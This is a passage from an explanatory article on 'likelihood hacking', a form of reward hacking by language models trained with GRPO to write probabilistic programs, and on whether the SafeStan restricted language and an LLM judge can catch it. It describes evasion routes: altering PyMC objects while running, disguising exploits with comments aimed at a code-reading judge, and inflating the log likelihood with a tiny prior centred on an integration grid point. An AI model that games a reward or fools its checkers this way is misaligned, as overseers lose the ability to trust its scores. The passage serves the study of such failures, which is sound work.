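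Training would be hard when there are many possible outcomes. If a program can produce a million equally likely data sets, two draws will almost never match each other or the real data. Nearly every reward is then 0, so GRPO gets almost no signal. Scores based on distance, such as the fair CRPS, reward near misses, so they provide a signal even with few draws, as in the European weather model described earlier.

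### What longer training could change

The training runs with SafeStan and the judge each lasted 12 steps. Even without safeguards, hacked programs were still rare after nearly 30 steps, so these experiments were a weak test of the checkers. In their August 2026 abstract, Karwowski and colleagues wrote that SafeStan "suppresses LH [likelihood hacking] under optimisation pressure". In the current version, they say only that the checkers rejected every family of exploits found so far, which fits the evidence better.

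Longer training might produce programs that the checkers miss. A program can alter PyMC's own objects while running, so inspecting the code beforehand cannot rule out every exploit. A judge that reads the code also reads its comments and variable names, so training could favour programs in which these make an exploit look legitimate.

The theorem about the safe language covers every program that obeys the rules, so it holds however long or cleverly a model searches for exploits. This is a strong argument for restricting the language instead of trying to recognise each exploit. But the theorem applies to a simplified language with exact real numbers and no recursion. Stan is a larger language, SafeStan is a prototype, and computers round numbers and approximate integrals.

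A model could exploit these approximations without breaking any rule of the language. Suppose the scorer averages over an unknown slope by summing over a grid with a spacing of 0.01. A safe program can give the slope a normal prior of width 0.00001, centred on one of the grid points. The prior has a total mass of 1, but the grid calculation gives a mass of about 399, which adds 6.0 to the log likelihood of any data set.

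With coin flips, such an error may push the reward above 0, which is impossible with a valid probability. Rewards for continuous data have no such ceiling, so to catch the error the scorer would have to recompute unusually high rewards with a finer grid or a different method.
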